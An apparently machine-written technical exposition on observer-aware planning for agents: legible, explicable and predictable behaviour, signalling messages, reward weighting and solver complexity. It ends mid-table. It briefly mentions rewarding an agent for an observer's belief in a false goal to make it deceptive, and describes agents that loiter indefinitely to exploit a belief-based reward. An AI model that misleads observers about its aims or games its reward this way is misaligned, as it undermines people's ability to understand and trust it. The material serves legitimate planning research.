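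For example, suppose the words read from top to bottom, S starts on top of M, and A and R are on the table. If the agent never drops a block, spelling either word takes eight actions. Putting R on A first adds two actions for ARMS, since the agent can later move R straight from A onto M. It adds four for RAMS, since the agent must move R out of the way before it can move A.

With β = 1 and equal priors, the legible policy's first action, picking up R, leaves the belief in ARMS at 0.5 because it is equally wasteful for both words. An agent holding R then puts it on A with probability 0.47 if it is spelling ARMS and 0.11 if it is spelling RAMS, so the belief rises to 0.81 at the second action. It reaches 0.89 at the third, when the agent picks up S and leaves R where it is. Under the most efficient policy, the belief stays at 0.5 for four actions and rises to 0.88 at the fifth, when the agent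 picks up R to put it on M. Over these five actions, the distance rewards add up to −1.4 for the legible policy and −3.0 for the most efficient one.

In Miura and Zilberstein's version, R may also miss A and land on the table. The blocks are then back where they started, but the observer saw the attempt and still assigns ARMS a probability of about 0.8. The agent may now do better to unstack S than to try again.

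### The car at the crossing

The types in an OAMDP can represent things other than goals. In Miura and Zilberstein's model of a self-driving car and a pedestrian, the types are "aware" and "not aware" of the pedestrian. The state consists of the car's position from 0 to 30, its speed from 0 to 4 and the pedestrian's position from 0 to 10. At each step the car can change its speed by up to 2, and the pedestrian moves forward by 1 with probability 0.9. The car receives a penalty of 1 for each step at a speed of 2 or 3, and 5 for each step at any other speed. If the car is between 17 and 21 while the pedestrian is between 4 and 8, they collide, and the penalty is 1,000. A car that is not aware of the pedestrian ignores the collision penalty.

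The most legible policy for an aware car is to brake immediately until it stops. An unaware car has no reason to do this, because each step at a standstill has a cost four units higher than driving normally. The car's β is 0.25, so an extra cost of four makes an action e^−1 ≈ 0.37 times as likely. With β = 1, the factor would be 0.02, and the model would predict that a single touch of the brakes convinces the pedestrian.

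In a second version, the observer does not know whether the crossing is close to the pedestrian or farther away. If it is far, the car and the pedestrian will not meet, so the car does not need to slow down. The most legible policy is then to accelerate before the crossing, because if the crossing were close, the car would probably have to stop soon and accelerating would be wasteful.

The pedestrian in this model walks on regardless of what the car does. Miura and Zilberstein admit that this is not strictly true, but consider it reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other way round. The model can therefore include a reward for reassuring the pedestrian, but not for the pedestrian crossing sooner as a result. They left tests with people to future work, so the example shows how the car should behave under the formula, not how pedestrians would react.

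### Other rewards in the same frame

Changing R or Θ gives quite different behaviour. To make an agent explicable, so that it seems to have a purpose, Miura and Zilberstein add the random agent from the previous section as a type θ₀ and use the reward −b(θ₀). A detour makes the random agent seem more probable to the observer, so the explicable agent takes the middle of the three roads, although that leaves the observer undecided between A and B.

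The idea comes from *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had measured explicability by how far a plan was from the plans people expected. Sreedharan and colleagues instead used the total probability the observer gives to models other than the random one. Under this measure, an action looks stranger when the agent has passed up many better ones, even if its own cost is unchanged. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) adds that earlier work on legibility in effect gave the random agent a prior of zero. This hides a problem, which Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate with an office robot that can move down, left and right but never up. To show that it is fetching coffee and not mail, the robot goes down past the point where it could still reach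 the mail. An observer who is sure these are the only two goals will understand, but anyone else may think the robot is going to empty the trash or has broken down.

An agent can also display a capability. In another version of the blocks world, R has an odd shape, and the observer does not know whether the agent can handle it. The types are "capable" and "incapable", and picking up R has a cost of 3 for an incapable agent instead of 1. An agent rewarded for the observer's belief in "capable" first picks up R and puts it down again. If that is its only reward, it may keep repeating this. The builder can also make an agent deceptive by rewarding it for the observer's belief in a false goal.

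Sometimes the observer mainly wants to know what the agent will not do. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, note that existing legibility methods need the true goal to be among the observer's candidates. In their example, a robot cleans a house with a safe, and the owner cares more about whether it will steal than about which floor it will clean next. They propose that the robot signal its intentions either by shutting itself out of the room with the safe or by moving away from the door early and taking another route. In their user study, people preferred the robot that moved away to both the one that shut itself out and one that only did its task efficiently. Rani and colleagues use their own measure of mistrust, but an OAMDP could express a similar aim by penalizing the observer's belief that the robot is a "thief" type.

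### Predictable behaviour

Predictability fits the original definition less well. Miura and Zilberstein considered two approaches. One equates predictable behaviour with efficient behaviour, so the agent can maximize its task reward. The other treats every possible future path as a type, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

Lepers and colleagues let the observer guess one step at a time instead. The observer knows the task and tries to predict the agent's next action, or in another version its next state. The type is then whatever the agent does next, so it changes at every step, whereas a type in an OAMDP is fixed. They call the resulting variant a predictable OAMDP, or pOAMDP. Its reward is

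R = (probability that the observer guesses right) − 1

If two actions are equally good, the observer guesses one at random, and the agent gets −0.5 for taking either. An action that the observer would not guess gives −1. With γ = 1, the total reward is minus the expected number of wrong guesses. Because the observer's guess depends only on the current state, an ordinary MDP solver is enough.

In mazes made of rooms and corridors, the resulting agent prefers corridors, where only one action makes sense. If it has to cross a room, it heads for a wall near the exit and follows it. One maze has two corridors that take equally long on average, but one of them has slippery cells where the agent may slide two cells instead of one. An agent whose objective is to make its next action predictable has no preference between them. If the objective is to make its next state predictable, the agent avoids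 the slippery corridor.

Lepers and colleagues had 17 people predict each move of an agent in seven mazes. People made 32.4 wrong guesses on average over all the mazes when the agent chose at random between equally short routes, and 10.8 when it followed the predictable policy, which took two extra steps in each of two mazes and none in the others. A third policy, which always broke ties in the same order, such as up before left, led to 17.8 wrong guesses. Most of the difference between this policy and the predictable one came from the largest maze, where people made 10.7 wrong guesses against 2.8. In the five simplest mazes, the fixed order did slightly better than the predictable policy, with 4.6 wrong guesses against 6.2. The model assumes an observer who never learns from earlier moves, but people quickly learned the agent's habit and made less than half as many mistakes in these mazes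 as the model predicted.

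## Deciding how much task performance to give up for clarity

A reward based only on the observer's belief ignores how much task performance the agent gives up to produce that belief. Suppose that the left and right roads both become 100 units longer. A left turn still raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88, because it still wastes two more units for an agent bound for B than for one bound for A. An agent rewarded only for belief would still turn left, even though this makes its route 101 units longer than necessary. Miura and Zilberstein pointed out in 2020 that the most legible policy can be arbitrarily worse at the task than the best one. In their example, a driver accelerates towards an intersection to show an oncoming car that it will have to wait before turning left. A driver who cares only about legibility may not stop even when the car in front slows down.

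Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem in robot motion. With two objects and no limit on how inefficient the path could be, every step of their optimization pushed the path further from the wrong object, and this would have continued indefinitely.

### Agents that loiter

Some agents never finish the task. A reward that is always positive, such as the probability of the true goal, encourages delay, but a negative reward does not always prevent it.

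Suppose that an agent on the left road has five steps to go, that the observer will learn nothing new on the way, and that each step adds a penalty equal to the observer's remaining doubt about A, which is 0.12. Driving on then adds a total penalty of 0.60. Now suppose the agent can also make a manoeuvre that doubles the odds in favour of A every time. The doubt, and so the penalty per step, falls to 0.063, 0.033, 0.017 and so on. These penalties add up to only 0.13 even if the agent repeats the manoeuvre forever, so the agent does better by never arriving.

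*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* shows an agent that behaves a little like this. The observer can see only one row of cells in a maze with three possible goals. An agent bound for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before moving on, unless the rest of the route is short. This makes sense because each return adds a fixed delay, while the agent benefits from a more confident observer for the rest of the journey.

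The paper's remedy is to add a small multiple of an ordinary task cost to the reward. If γ is 1 and every step costs at least some fixed amount, a journey that never ends has an infinite cost, so the agent will finish if it can. This guarantee fails if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of 0.01 penalties adds up to just 1, which may be less than the agent gains by staying. Even when the agent does finish, it may loiter first. Each move in the maze already had a cost of 0.01, yet the agent's discounted travel cost was 0.15 for the left goal and 0.18 for the middle one, compared with 0.13 and 0.11 under the most efficient policy. In return, the combined score for travel and belief improved from −4.12 to −3.59 for the left goal and from −3.56 to −3.10 for the middle one.

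### Putting a price on belief

The simplest way to balance the two aims is a weighted sum:

R = task reward + w × b(g\*)

Here w is the amount of task reward that the agent will give up to raise the belief in its true goal from 0 to 1 for one step. For an agent bound for A, the left road earns one unit less task reward than the middle road and raises the belief by 0.38. If the gain in belief lasts one step, the detour is worthwhile when 0.38w is greater than 1, which means w is above about 2.6. If the gain lasts k steps, with no new evidence on either road, it counts k times and the threshold falls to about 2.6/k.

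The threshold also depends on β, because the same turn convinces some observers more than others:

| β | Gain in belief | Minimum w, 1 step | Minimum w, 5 steps | Minimum w, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A weight that makes sense on a short road can therefore be far too high on a long one. With w = 1 and β = 1, the agent takes the middle road if the observer's uncertainty will last two steps, but the left road if it will last three.

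An advantage of the weighted sum is that the agent signals less to an observer who is already fairly sure. If the belief in A starts at 0.9, a left turn raises it by only 0.085, and the one-step threshold rises to 11.7. The drawback is that the task doesn't determine w. Designers usually choose it by trying several values and looking at the resulting behaviour, or by working out what the observer's belief is worth, which requires some knowledge of what the observer will do.

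### Limiting the loss

It may be easier to say how much performance the agent can afford to lose. The standard tool for this is a constrained MDP, which maximizes one objective while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Miura and Zilberstein decided against it because the usual solution method, linear programming, needs variables for every reachable state. In a legible MDP, each state includes the observer's belief, so there may be far too many. They limit the loss at each step instead. In every state s, the agent may choose an action a only if

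V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ δ

where V\*(s) is the value of the best action for the task. Among the actions that remain, it chooses the most legible.

On the three roads, V\* is −4 and the losses are 0 for the middle, 1 for the left and 3 for the right. The agent turns left if δ is at least 1. It would do so even if the turn raised the belief by only 0.01, because δ limits the loss regardless of how much clarity the agent gains. In the blocks example, if the agent never drops a block, the legible policy for ARMS loses two units, both when it picks up R. Putting R on A then loses nothing more, because putting it back on the table would be just as bad. Any δ below 2 therefore rules out both moves.

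A limit on lost task performance is most useful for preventing disasters. If a crash reduces the return by 1,000, then δ = 5 rules out any action that adds more than half a percentage point to the risk of a crash, however legible the action is. With a weighted sum, a high enough weight w on legibility could justify that risk.

But losses add up over a task. An agent that makes ten decisions with δ = 1 may lose ten units. To keep the total loss over H decisions within L, a builder can set δ to L/H. The limit also doesn't always prevent loitering. In a grid where every step has a reward of −1 and the agent can move up, down, left or right, standing still loses one unit and stepping backwards loses two. With δ = 2, the agent can go back and forth forever without breaking the rule. With δ below 1, it can't stand still or step backwards, but it also can't take a detour and can only choose between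 equally short routes. The 2020 paper is an extended abstract and does not measure how legibility changes with δ. A longer paper, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

Dragan and Srinivasa limited the cost of the whole path, which is easier when a robot follows one fixed path. They also showed that when the path reaches the limit, the optimization is like maximizing a weighted sum, legibility minus λ times the cost, where the limit determines λ.

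They tested the effect of the limit on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which it was. Some people saw the direct path, and others saw paths with limits from 10 to 320, in units of the cost function. Paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct one. The average score peaked at 40 and did not fall significantly at higher limits. In a follow-up with 90 people, the video stopped halfway. Those who saw the path with a limit of 40 were more confident of the goal than those who saw the one with a limit of 320, and were less inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula still gave higher scores to the less direct paths, so people's answers are a better basis for setting the limit.

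### Stopping at a threshold

The threshold reward described earlier gives the agent no reason to repeat a signal once the observer is sure enough. The agent then needs the ordinary task reward as an incentive to finish the task.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, just above the belief that a left turn produces, and neither road offers more evidence until the agent arrives. The agent is then penalized for five units of travel on the left road or four on the middle one, so it takes the middle road and signals nothing. The builder also has to decide what should happen if the belief falls back below the threshold. If the observer thinks the agent may change its goal, the belief could reach a threshold of 0.85 and fall below it one uninformative step later.

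### Looking purposeful as well

Explicability limits a detour in a different way, by penalizing behaviour that looks aimless. In Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 maze, a legible agent bound for A first heads south, away from both goals, which makes it look more like the random agent θ₀. When they added θ₀ to the types and combined the two rewards, the agent made a smaller detour. The combination also gives an agent a reason to stop demonstrating that it can lift an odd-shaped block.

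This effect can be strong, as in the three-road example. If the random agent has a prior of 0.1, as before, taking the left road instead of the middle one raises the belief in A by only 0.23 and the belief in the random agent by 0.15. Adding the random type raises the one-step threshold for w from 2.6 to 4.4, because some of the belief that would have gone to A now goes to the random agent. Also penalizing the agent by w times the belief in the random agent raises the threshold to 12.9. If the weight on this penalty is more than about 1.5 times w, the agent doesn't turn left for any value of w.

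Explicability also discourages loitering. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, an agent rewarded only for being explicable reached its goal without any extra task cost, since normal behaviour includes reaching the goal. But its behaviour gave no information about which of the three goals it was heading for. So an explicability reward cannot replace a legibility reward, and using both gives the builder a second weight to choose.

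### Sending a message instead

A detour may not be worthwhile if the agent can tell the observer where it is going. In the 2024 model of Miura and Zilberstein, the agent chooses a task action and a message at each step, and it can stay silent by choosing the message "nil". Messages do not affect the physical state, but they may carry a penalty. The reward is λ times the task reward plus 1 − λ times a reward for the observer's belief, so the weight w is (1 − λ)/λ.

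The observer updates its belief on both parts of the choice. In the paper's noise model, an agent sends a true message with probability α (0.4 in the experiments), a false one with probability ε (0.1), and nothing otherwise. With two goals and one possible message for each, the message "A" multiplies the odds in favour of A by α/ε = 4.

Suppose that the agent at the three roads can send one such message for 0.25 units. An undecided observer who hears "A" and sees the agent take the middle road has a belief of 0.80 in A. If the agent turns left as well, the belief is 0.97. Counting the gain for one step, the best choices are:

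| Weight on belief | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Middle road, no message |
| 0.83 to 6.0 | Middle road and message |
| Above 6.0 | Left road and message |

The message, which sacrifices little task performance, raises the weight at which the detour becomes worthwhile from 2.6 to 6.0. The message and the detour are mostly substitutes here because both distinguish A from B.

Movement and messages can also complement each other. One of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes has five possible goals, and the only available messages are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The agent is heading for C, a green square. Moving northeast makes B and D less likely but leaves A, C and E equally plausible. The message "green" then makes E less likely, and "square" makes A less likely. The agent waits until its movements have made D unlikely because, if it had said "green" at the start, the observer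 would still have had to consider D.

Messages are especially useful when chance makes actions ambiguous. In another example, a robot arm sorts food waste, nappies and water bottles into bins, but sometimes misses. If a bottle lands in the trash, an observer cannot tell whether the robot missed the recycling bin or does not know that bottles belong there. The robot can prevent this confusion by announcing its intended bin, but it has to decide when the added clarity is worth the penalty for making the announcement.

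Miura and Zilberstein tested the model on 60 random mazes, with message costs of up to 0.25, and 30 random sorting problems, with message costs of up to 0.5. They used a tree search, which simulates many possible futures. A standard search has to try every combination of action and message, including false messages that are never a good idea. Choosing the message and the action in separate stages improved the results on some problems, most clearly in sorting, and rarely made them worse. These experiments compare search methods without human participants, and do not show how often messages replaced detours.

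The noise model is also rather crude. It treats each repetition of a message as fresh evidence, so saying "A" twice raises the belief to 0.94, although a person would learn little from the repetition. It also assumes that silence is equally likely for every goal, so the observer infers nothing when an agent that could have spoken stays silent.

### Signalling to people who are suspicious

A message is little help if the user doubts the robot's honesty. Rani and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with a safe. A user convinced that the robot intends to steal will not be reassured by a message denying it, so their robot signals through its actions instead.

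The method starts with a list of forbidden acts, each defined as an action in a particular state. It then solves the MDP for an imaginary thief who is rewarded only for these acts. The thief's Q-value for an action shows how useful that action would be to someone planning a theft. If the Q-value is zero, theft is impossible from then on.

In preemptive commitment, the robot gets a heavy penalty at every step until the thief's Q-value is zero, and only then gets its normal task reward, so it hurries to close the door to the room with the safe. This works only if the environment has an irreversible step, because the robot can never rule out a theft when every state can be reached from every other.

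In legible avoidance, the robot chooses the action with the lowest Q-value for the thief in as many states as it can, as long as its expected task reward stays above a minimum ℓ. Without this minimum, it could avoid suspicion by doing nothing. The minimum constrains the whole policy, and Miura and Zilberstein considered this kind of constraint too computationally demanding. It is easier to handle here because the thief's Q-values depend only on the physical state, so the planner does not have to track belief. Even so, solving the problem took between 0.14 and 24 seconds on grids of at most 112 cells, compared with less than 0.05 seconds for preemptive commitment.

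Rani and colleagues then asked 30 people to protect a valuable item from a robot that an unknown person had sent. Each participant saw one example of each behaviour and could stop the robot at any time. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale:

| | Efficient | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to intend harm | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
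| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

Legible avoidance was significantly better than both alternatives on the first two measures, but the differences in overall trust were not significant. The percentages in the last row correspond to only four, eight and two people. Still, preemptive commitment surprisingly did no better than ordinary efficiency, although it is the only one of the three that makes harm impossible. To close off the room, the robot first had to move closer to the valuable item, which looked like the start of a theft, and Rani and colleagues suggest that this is why people stopped it.

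### When nobody needs to know

Informing the observer better often has no value, though all these methods assume that it does. Suppose that the observer has to choose between waiting at A and waiting at B, and loses L units by choosing wrongly. If the observer is undecided, a left turn removes a 50% chance of a mistake, so the detour is worthwhile for the pair if L is more than 2. But if the observer already assigns A a probability of 0.6, they will wait at A anyway. A left turn would raise that probability to 0.92, and the agent would receive a belief reward for this, but the observer's choice would not change.

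*Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) disputes two assumptions in work on legible motion, that the observer always needs the information and that sooner is better. If a robot is bringing one of several identical boxes to a person on an assembly line, it hardly matters which box the person expects. Lo and colleagues therefore don't reward the robot for what its partner believes. The robot predicts what its partner will do under each possible belief and chooses the action that is best for the team. It signals only if the improvement in the partner's actions outweighs the task performance lost by signalling.

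This also determines when to signal. In Lo and colleagues' test case, a robot leads a person along a corridor to one of several entrances. The person should walk straight ahead until they get close to the first entrance, whatever the goal is, so an early signal is useless. Near the entrance, an uncertain person might stop and delay both, but a slight swerve past it is then enough to show that the goal is further on. In a study with people, participants rated this robot at least as highly as one using legible motion on all 18 survey questions. Lo and colleagues chose the corridor partly because early signals are wasteful there, so the advantage may be smaller in tasks where the partner needs to know the goal immediately.

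This method removes the need to tune a weight, but the builder has to model the partner's choices and their value to the team. That may be impossible for a robot that passes hundreds of strangers. A rough estimate of the loss from a wrong guess can still help set w in a simpler model. If an observer makes a single decision, guesses each goal with probability equal to their belief in it, and loses L for a wrong guess, their expected loss is L × (1 − b(g\*)). This is equivalent to setting w = L for one step. On the three roads, the agent should then turn left only if L is more than about 2.6 units.

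## Computing a policy when the reward depends on belief

Once the builder has chosen an observer model and a reward, an algorithm has to find the best policy. For an ordinary MDP this is routine. The standard algorithm, value iteration, stores one number V(s) for each state, an estimate of the total reward that an optimal agent would still earn from there. It then improves all the estimates repeatedly:

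V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

In the courier's problem, this gives the starting point a value of −5, the Q-value of heading for the crossing.

### Why the usual solvers fail

Value iteration assumes that a state has the same value however the agent reached it. In the blocks example, a failed attempt to put R on A leaves the blocks as they were but raises the observer's belief in ARMS from 0.5 to about 0.8. With the distance reward, the reward for this arrangement is −0.71 before the attempt and about −0.28 after it, so no single V(s) is right for both visits.

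POMDP solvers already work with beliefs, so they are a possible replacement, but most of them rely on the value being piecewise linear in the belief. Suppose a doctor's patient is ill with probability p. Treatment is worth 6 if the patient is ill and −2 if not, while waiting is worth −4 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The expected value of treatment is then 8p − 2 and that of waiting is −4p. Both are straight lines in p, and the best value at any p is the higher of the two. A solver can compute the value of any belief from the two end points of each line, which it stores as an α-vector. Adding tests and later decisions adds more lines, but the value still consists of straight pieces.

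Miura and Zilberstein point out that an OAMDP's value need not have this form, because its reward may not be linear in the belief. With two goals the distance reward is linear, but the value may still not have this form. Suppose that the reward is the belief in A after a left turn on the three roads, with β = 1. Starting beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give rewards of 0.45, 0.88 and 0.985. The middle reward is above 0.72, the midpoint of a straight line between the outer two. The curve therefore bulges upwards, which the highest of several straight lines never does.

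The bulge comes from the denominator in Bayes' rule. A doctor does not know how a test will turn out, so a POMDP solver multiplies the value of each new belief by the probability of the result that leads to it, which cancels the denominator. For the left turn, the product would be 0.26 × b, where b is the starting belief in A, and its graph would be a straight line. But the agent knows that it is going to A and has no reason to average over the observer's uncertainty, so the denominator remains.

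Some solvers require only that value change gradually with belief. *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous epsilon-Optimal Value Functions* (Fehr, Buffet and colleagues, 2018) proved that if a POMDP's reward changes gradually with belief, so does its value over a finite number of steps. An algorithm can then use the value at one belief to bound the values at nearby beliefs. In an OAMDP, however, nearby beliefs can have very different values. Suppose an agent heading for B can never take a certain shortcut, but agents heading for A or C can. An observer who gives B a probability of 0.9999 and A the other 0.0001 will be certain of A after seeing the agent take the shortcut. An observer who gives the 0.0001 to C instead will be certain of C. An agent heading for A would earn the best possible reward with the first observer and the worst with the second.

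### Adding the belief to the state

The remedy is to use the larger MDP described earlier, and store a value for each combination of state and belief:

V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a, b) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′, b′)]

Here b′ is the observer's updated belief. The starting arrangement of the blocks now has one value for a belief of 0.5 and another for 0.8. The reward again depends only on the current enlarged state and the action.

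There are infinitely many beliefs, but each possible next state leads to only one new belief. Starting from a known belief, a program can therefore lay out all possible futures as a tree.

The difficulty is the size of the tree. In the maze from the 2021 paper, each step can end in up to nine places, and each movement changes the observer's belief differently. That allows up to 59,049 sequences of movements in five steps and about 3.5 billion in ten. Ordinary value iteration needs only one number per cell, however long the task. Miura and Zilberstein call this difficulty the curse of history in their 2024 paper on messages.

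### How hard the exact problem is

Miura and Zilberstein asked in 2021 whether a better algorithm could avoid this difficulty. They proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide, given an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer, a number of steps H and a threshold K, whether some history-dependent policy has an expected total reward of at least K. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

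The question is in PSPACE. A program can check a policy by going through the tree one branch at a time. A ten-step tree may have billions of branches, but the program only has to store the current one and a running total. A nondeterministic program can find the policy by guessing the action at each decision, and because NPSPACE = PSPACE, a deterministic program can also do this in polynomial memory. The proof assumes that H is at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the input and that the reward can be computed in polynomial memory.

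Miura and Zilberstein show that the question is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating logical formulas into OAMDPs. An example is "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that x₁ and x₂ differ", where each variable is true or false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

In the translation, the process goes through the variables in order. Chance sets each "for every" variable to true or false with equal probability, and the agent sets each "there is" variable. The physical state records only the latest value, so the observer's belief has to store the earlier ones. Each variable has its own type. Setting x₁ to false leads to a state that is impossible for the first type, so the observer's belief in that type drops to zero and stays there. At the end, the reward function reads a belief of zero as "false" and any other belief as "true". The reward is 1 if these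 values make the formula true and 0 otherwise.

A policy is worth exactly 1 only if it makes the formula true whatever values are drawn at random. In the example, the agent sees x₁, picks the opposite for x₂ and always earns 1. If the order is reversed, to "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ they differ", the agent must choose x₁ first. The random x₂ then matches it half the time, so the best policy is worth 0.5 and the formula is false. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether an OAMDP has a policy worth 1 could therefore decide all such formulas quickly.

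Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best policy is still NP-hard even when the policy is stationary, meaning that it ignores history, and every action has a certain outcome. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This time they translate 3SAT, the problem of finding values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The agent goes through the clauses and chooses true or false each time a variable appears. It moves on to the next clause as soon as it satisfies the current one, and it reaches a dead end if it fails a clause.

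The agent could make x₁ true in one clause and false in another, but the belief records every choice, and the reward is 1 only if the agent reaches the end without assigning a variable both values. Since the agent never faces the same choice twice, finding a fixed sequence of actions would be just as hard as finding a stationary policy.

### What the theorems do not settle

A polynomial-time algorithm for all OAMDPs with Bayesian observers would imply P = PSPACE, and one for the stationary version would imply P = NP. Most computer scientists expect both equations to be false, but nobody has disproved either. The theorems also concern the worst case, so many particular OAMDPs may be easy to solve.

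Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. Finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, like OAMDPs, so a polynomial-time translation from OAMDPs to POMDPs must exist. But the translation uses logical formulas as an intermediate step, and Miura and Zilberstein do not think that solving the resulting POMDP would be worthwhile. Interactive POMDPs are thought to be much harder, with a running time doubly exponential in the input size. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* extends the PSPACE-completeness result to observers who see only part of what happens.

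The OAMDPs in the proofs are also very different from a typical legibility problem. A formula with 50 variables needs 52 types, one for each variable and two for bookkeeping. The reward is an arbitrary logical test of which beliefs are zero, whereas a legibility reward rises smoothly as the observer becomes surer of the truth. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann policy and the same transitions for every goal, no possible movement reduces a belief to zero, so the belief could not store the variables in this way.

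The proofs therefore do not establish whether a legibility reward with two goals is hard to maximize. With two goals the belief is a single number, but that number can be different after every history, so an exact solution may still need a very large tree. An approximate solution may need a smaller tree, because many of those numbers will be close together.

### Searching for the best branch with AO\*

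Miura and Zilberstein tried two algorithms that search the tree of possible futures directly. The exact one, AO\*, works on graphs without cycles in which some nodes are the agent's choices and others are chance events. An OAMDP with a fixed number of steps has no cycles because every step moves forward in time.

AO\* keeps track of the plan that looks best so far. It extends an incomplete part of that plan, estimates the value of the new nodes, and passes the estimates back up to the root. If the plan now looks worse than an alternative, AO\* switches to the alternative. It stops when the best plan is complete.

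Suppose that the agent at the three roads is heading for A, that its reward is the negative distance, that each unit of cost takes one step, and that the observer learns nothing after the first turn. Every step then adds a penalty of 0.17 on the left road, 0.71 on the middle one and 1.25 on the right. AO\* examines one step down each road and then follows the left one, which has the lowest penalty so far. The left road reaches A at the fifth step with a total of 0.84. One step on the middle road has a total of only 0.71, so AO\* examines a second step there, which brings that total to 1.41. The totals on the other two roads are now both above 0.84 and further steps can only add to them, so AO\* can stop after examining 8 of the 16 steps on the three roads.

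In this example, AO\* estimated the reward from all unexamined steps as zero. The result is guaranteed to be optimal if the estimates are never lower than the best reward actually attainable, so zero is always safe when rewards are never positive. More realistic estimates would let AO\* discard bad plans sooner, but Miura and Zilberstein found it hard to devise safe ones for all the different kinds of observer-aware behaviour, so they used none.

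### Sampling futures with UCT

UCT learns which branches are worth examining by simulating many possible futures. Each simulation starts at the root. At every node it has already explored, UCT picks the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + C × √(2 × ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, a) is the number of times UCT has tried a there, and C controls how much it explores. Suppose C = 1 and a node has had 100 visits. The left road has averaged −0.85 over 80 tries and the right road −1.2 over 5. The left road's score is −0.51 and the right road's is 0.16, so UCT chooses the right road over the left for now, because five tries are too few to rule it out.

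When a simulation reaches a new node, UCT adds it to the tree. Miura and Zilberstein make a first estimate of the node's value by running the most efficient policy for the task from there ten times and averaging the results. UCT then uses this estimate to update the average value of each action that led to the node.

UCT is an anytime algorithm, so a user can stop it at any point and take the best action found so far. In *Action Selection for MDPs*, Bonet and Geffner (2012) consider this an important reason such methods succeed, as they choose good actions when time is short and almost optimal ones when there is plenty. In *Trial-based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, Keller and Helmert add that UCT can use estimates that AO\* could not safely rely on.

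An agent can also run UCT while it acts, so it doesn't have to plan for situations that never arise. In their 2024 experiments with messages, Miura and Zilberstein ran 10,000 simulations before each step, with a horizon of 50 steps. But UCT finds the best policy only if it runs for long enough, and after any fixed number of simulations the user can't tell how far the current policy is from the best one.

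### The tests of 2021

Miura and Zilberstein ran both algorithms on six problems, two each for the maze, the blocks and the self-driving car. AO\* had 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. UCT ran up to 100,000 simulations, and they averaged its results over ten runs.

AO\* ran out of time or memory on the legible maze and on the problem where the car has to show it is aware of the pedestrian. It did better with the blocks, where it could prune a large part of the search tree. UCT improved on the most efficient task policy in every problem except a maze problem that involved explicability, where the efficient policy was already optimal.

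Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder, except in the blocks problem where the agent has to look both capable and purposeful, and the problem in which a car shows whether the crossing is close or far. In both, the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps, so a longer horizon added little work.

The most efficient policy is a weak baseline because it ignores the observer. Where AO\* failed, there was no optimal value to compare with UCT's result. The reported times also exclude computing the Q-values for the observer model.

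### Dividing beliefs into a grid

Miura and colleagues returned to value iteration in 2024 with two algorithms that have theoretical guarantees. Grid-VI replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a regular grid. With two goals and a resolution of 10, for instance, the grid contains beliefs in A of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Grid-VI then runs value iteration over every combination of state and grid point.

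Most updated beliefs fall between grid points, so any grid method has to estimate their values. Rounding to the nearest point can discard weak evidence. A belief that rises from 0.5 to 0.54 goes back to 0.5, however often the agent repeats the signal. Interpolation avoids this by estimating the value at 0.88, for example, as 0.2 times the value at 0.8 plus 0.8 times the value at 0.9.

With interpolation and γ below 1, the values on the grid converge, because every round shrinks the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it by a factor of at least 100. The grid itself causes a further error that more rounds don't remove, and a grid that is fine enough for one observer can be much too coarse for another who draws stronger conclusions. For example, if an observer's belief in A is 0.05, halfway between two grid points, and β = 1, a left turn raises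 the belief to 0.28, while interpolating between the results for 0 and 0.1 gives 0.23. With β = 3, the correct result is 0.96, but interpolation gives only 0.49.

The errors in this example also go in the opposite direction from those in a POMDP. *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* used a finite grid to calculate upper and lower bounds on a POMDP's value. A POMDP's value function is convex, so interpolation can't make it too low. Guarantees for OAMDPs can't rely on convexity.

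The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of goals. At a resolution of 10, each grid point is a way of sharing out ten tenths of belief among n goals, and there are (n + 9)! / (10! × (n − 1)!) ways to do this. Each point then needs a value for every state:

| Goals | Grid points, resolution 10 | Values to store for 100 states | Grid points, resolution 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,100 | 21 |
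| 3 | 66 | 6,600 | 231 |
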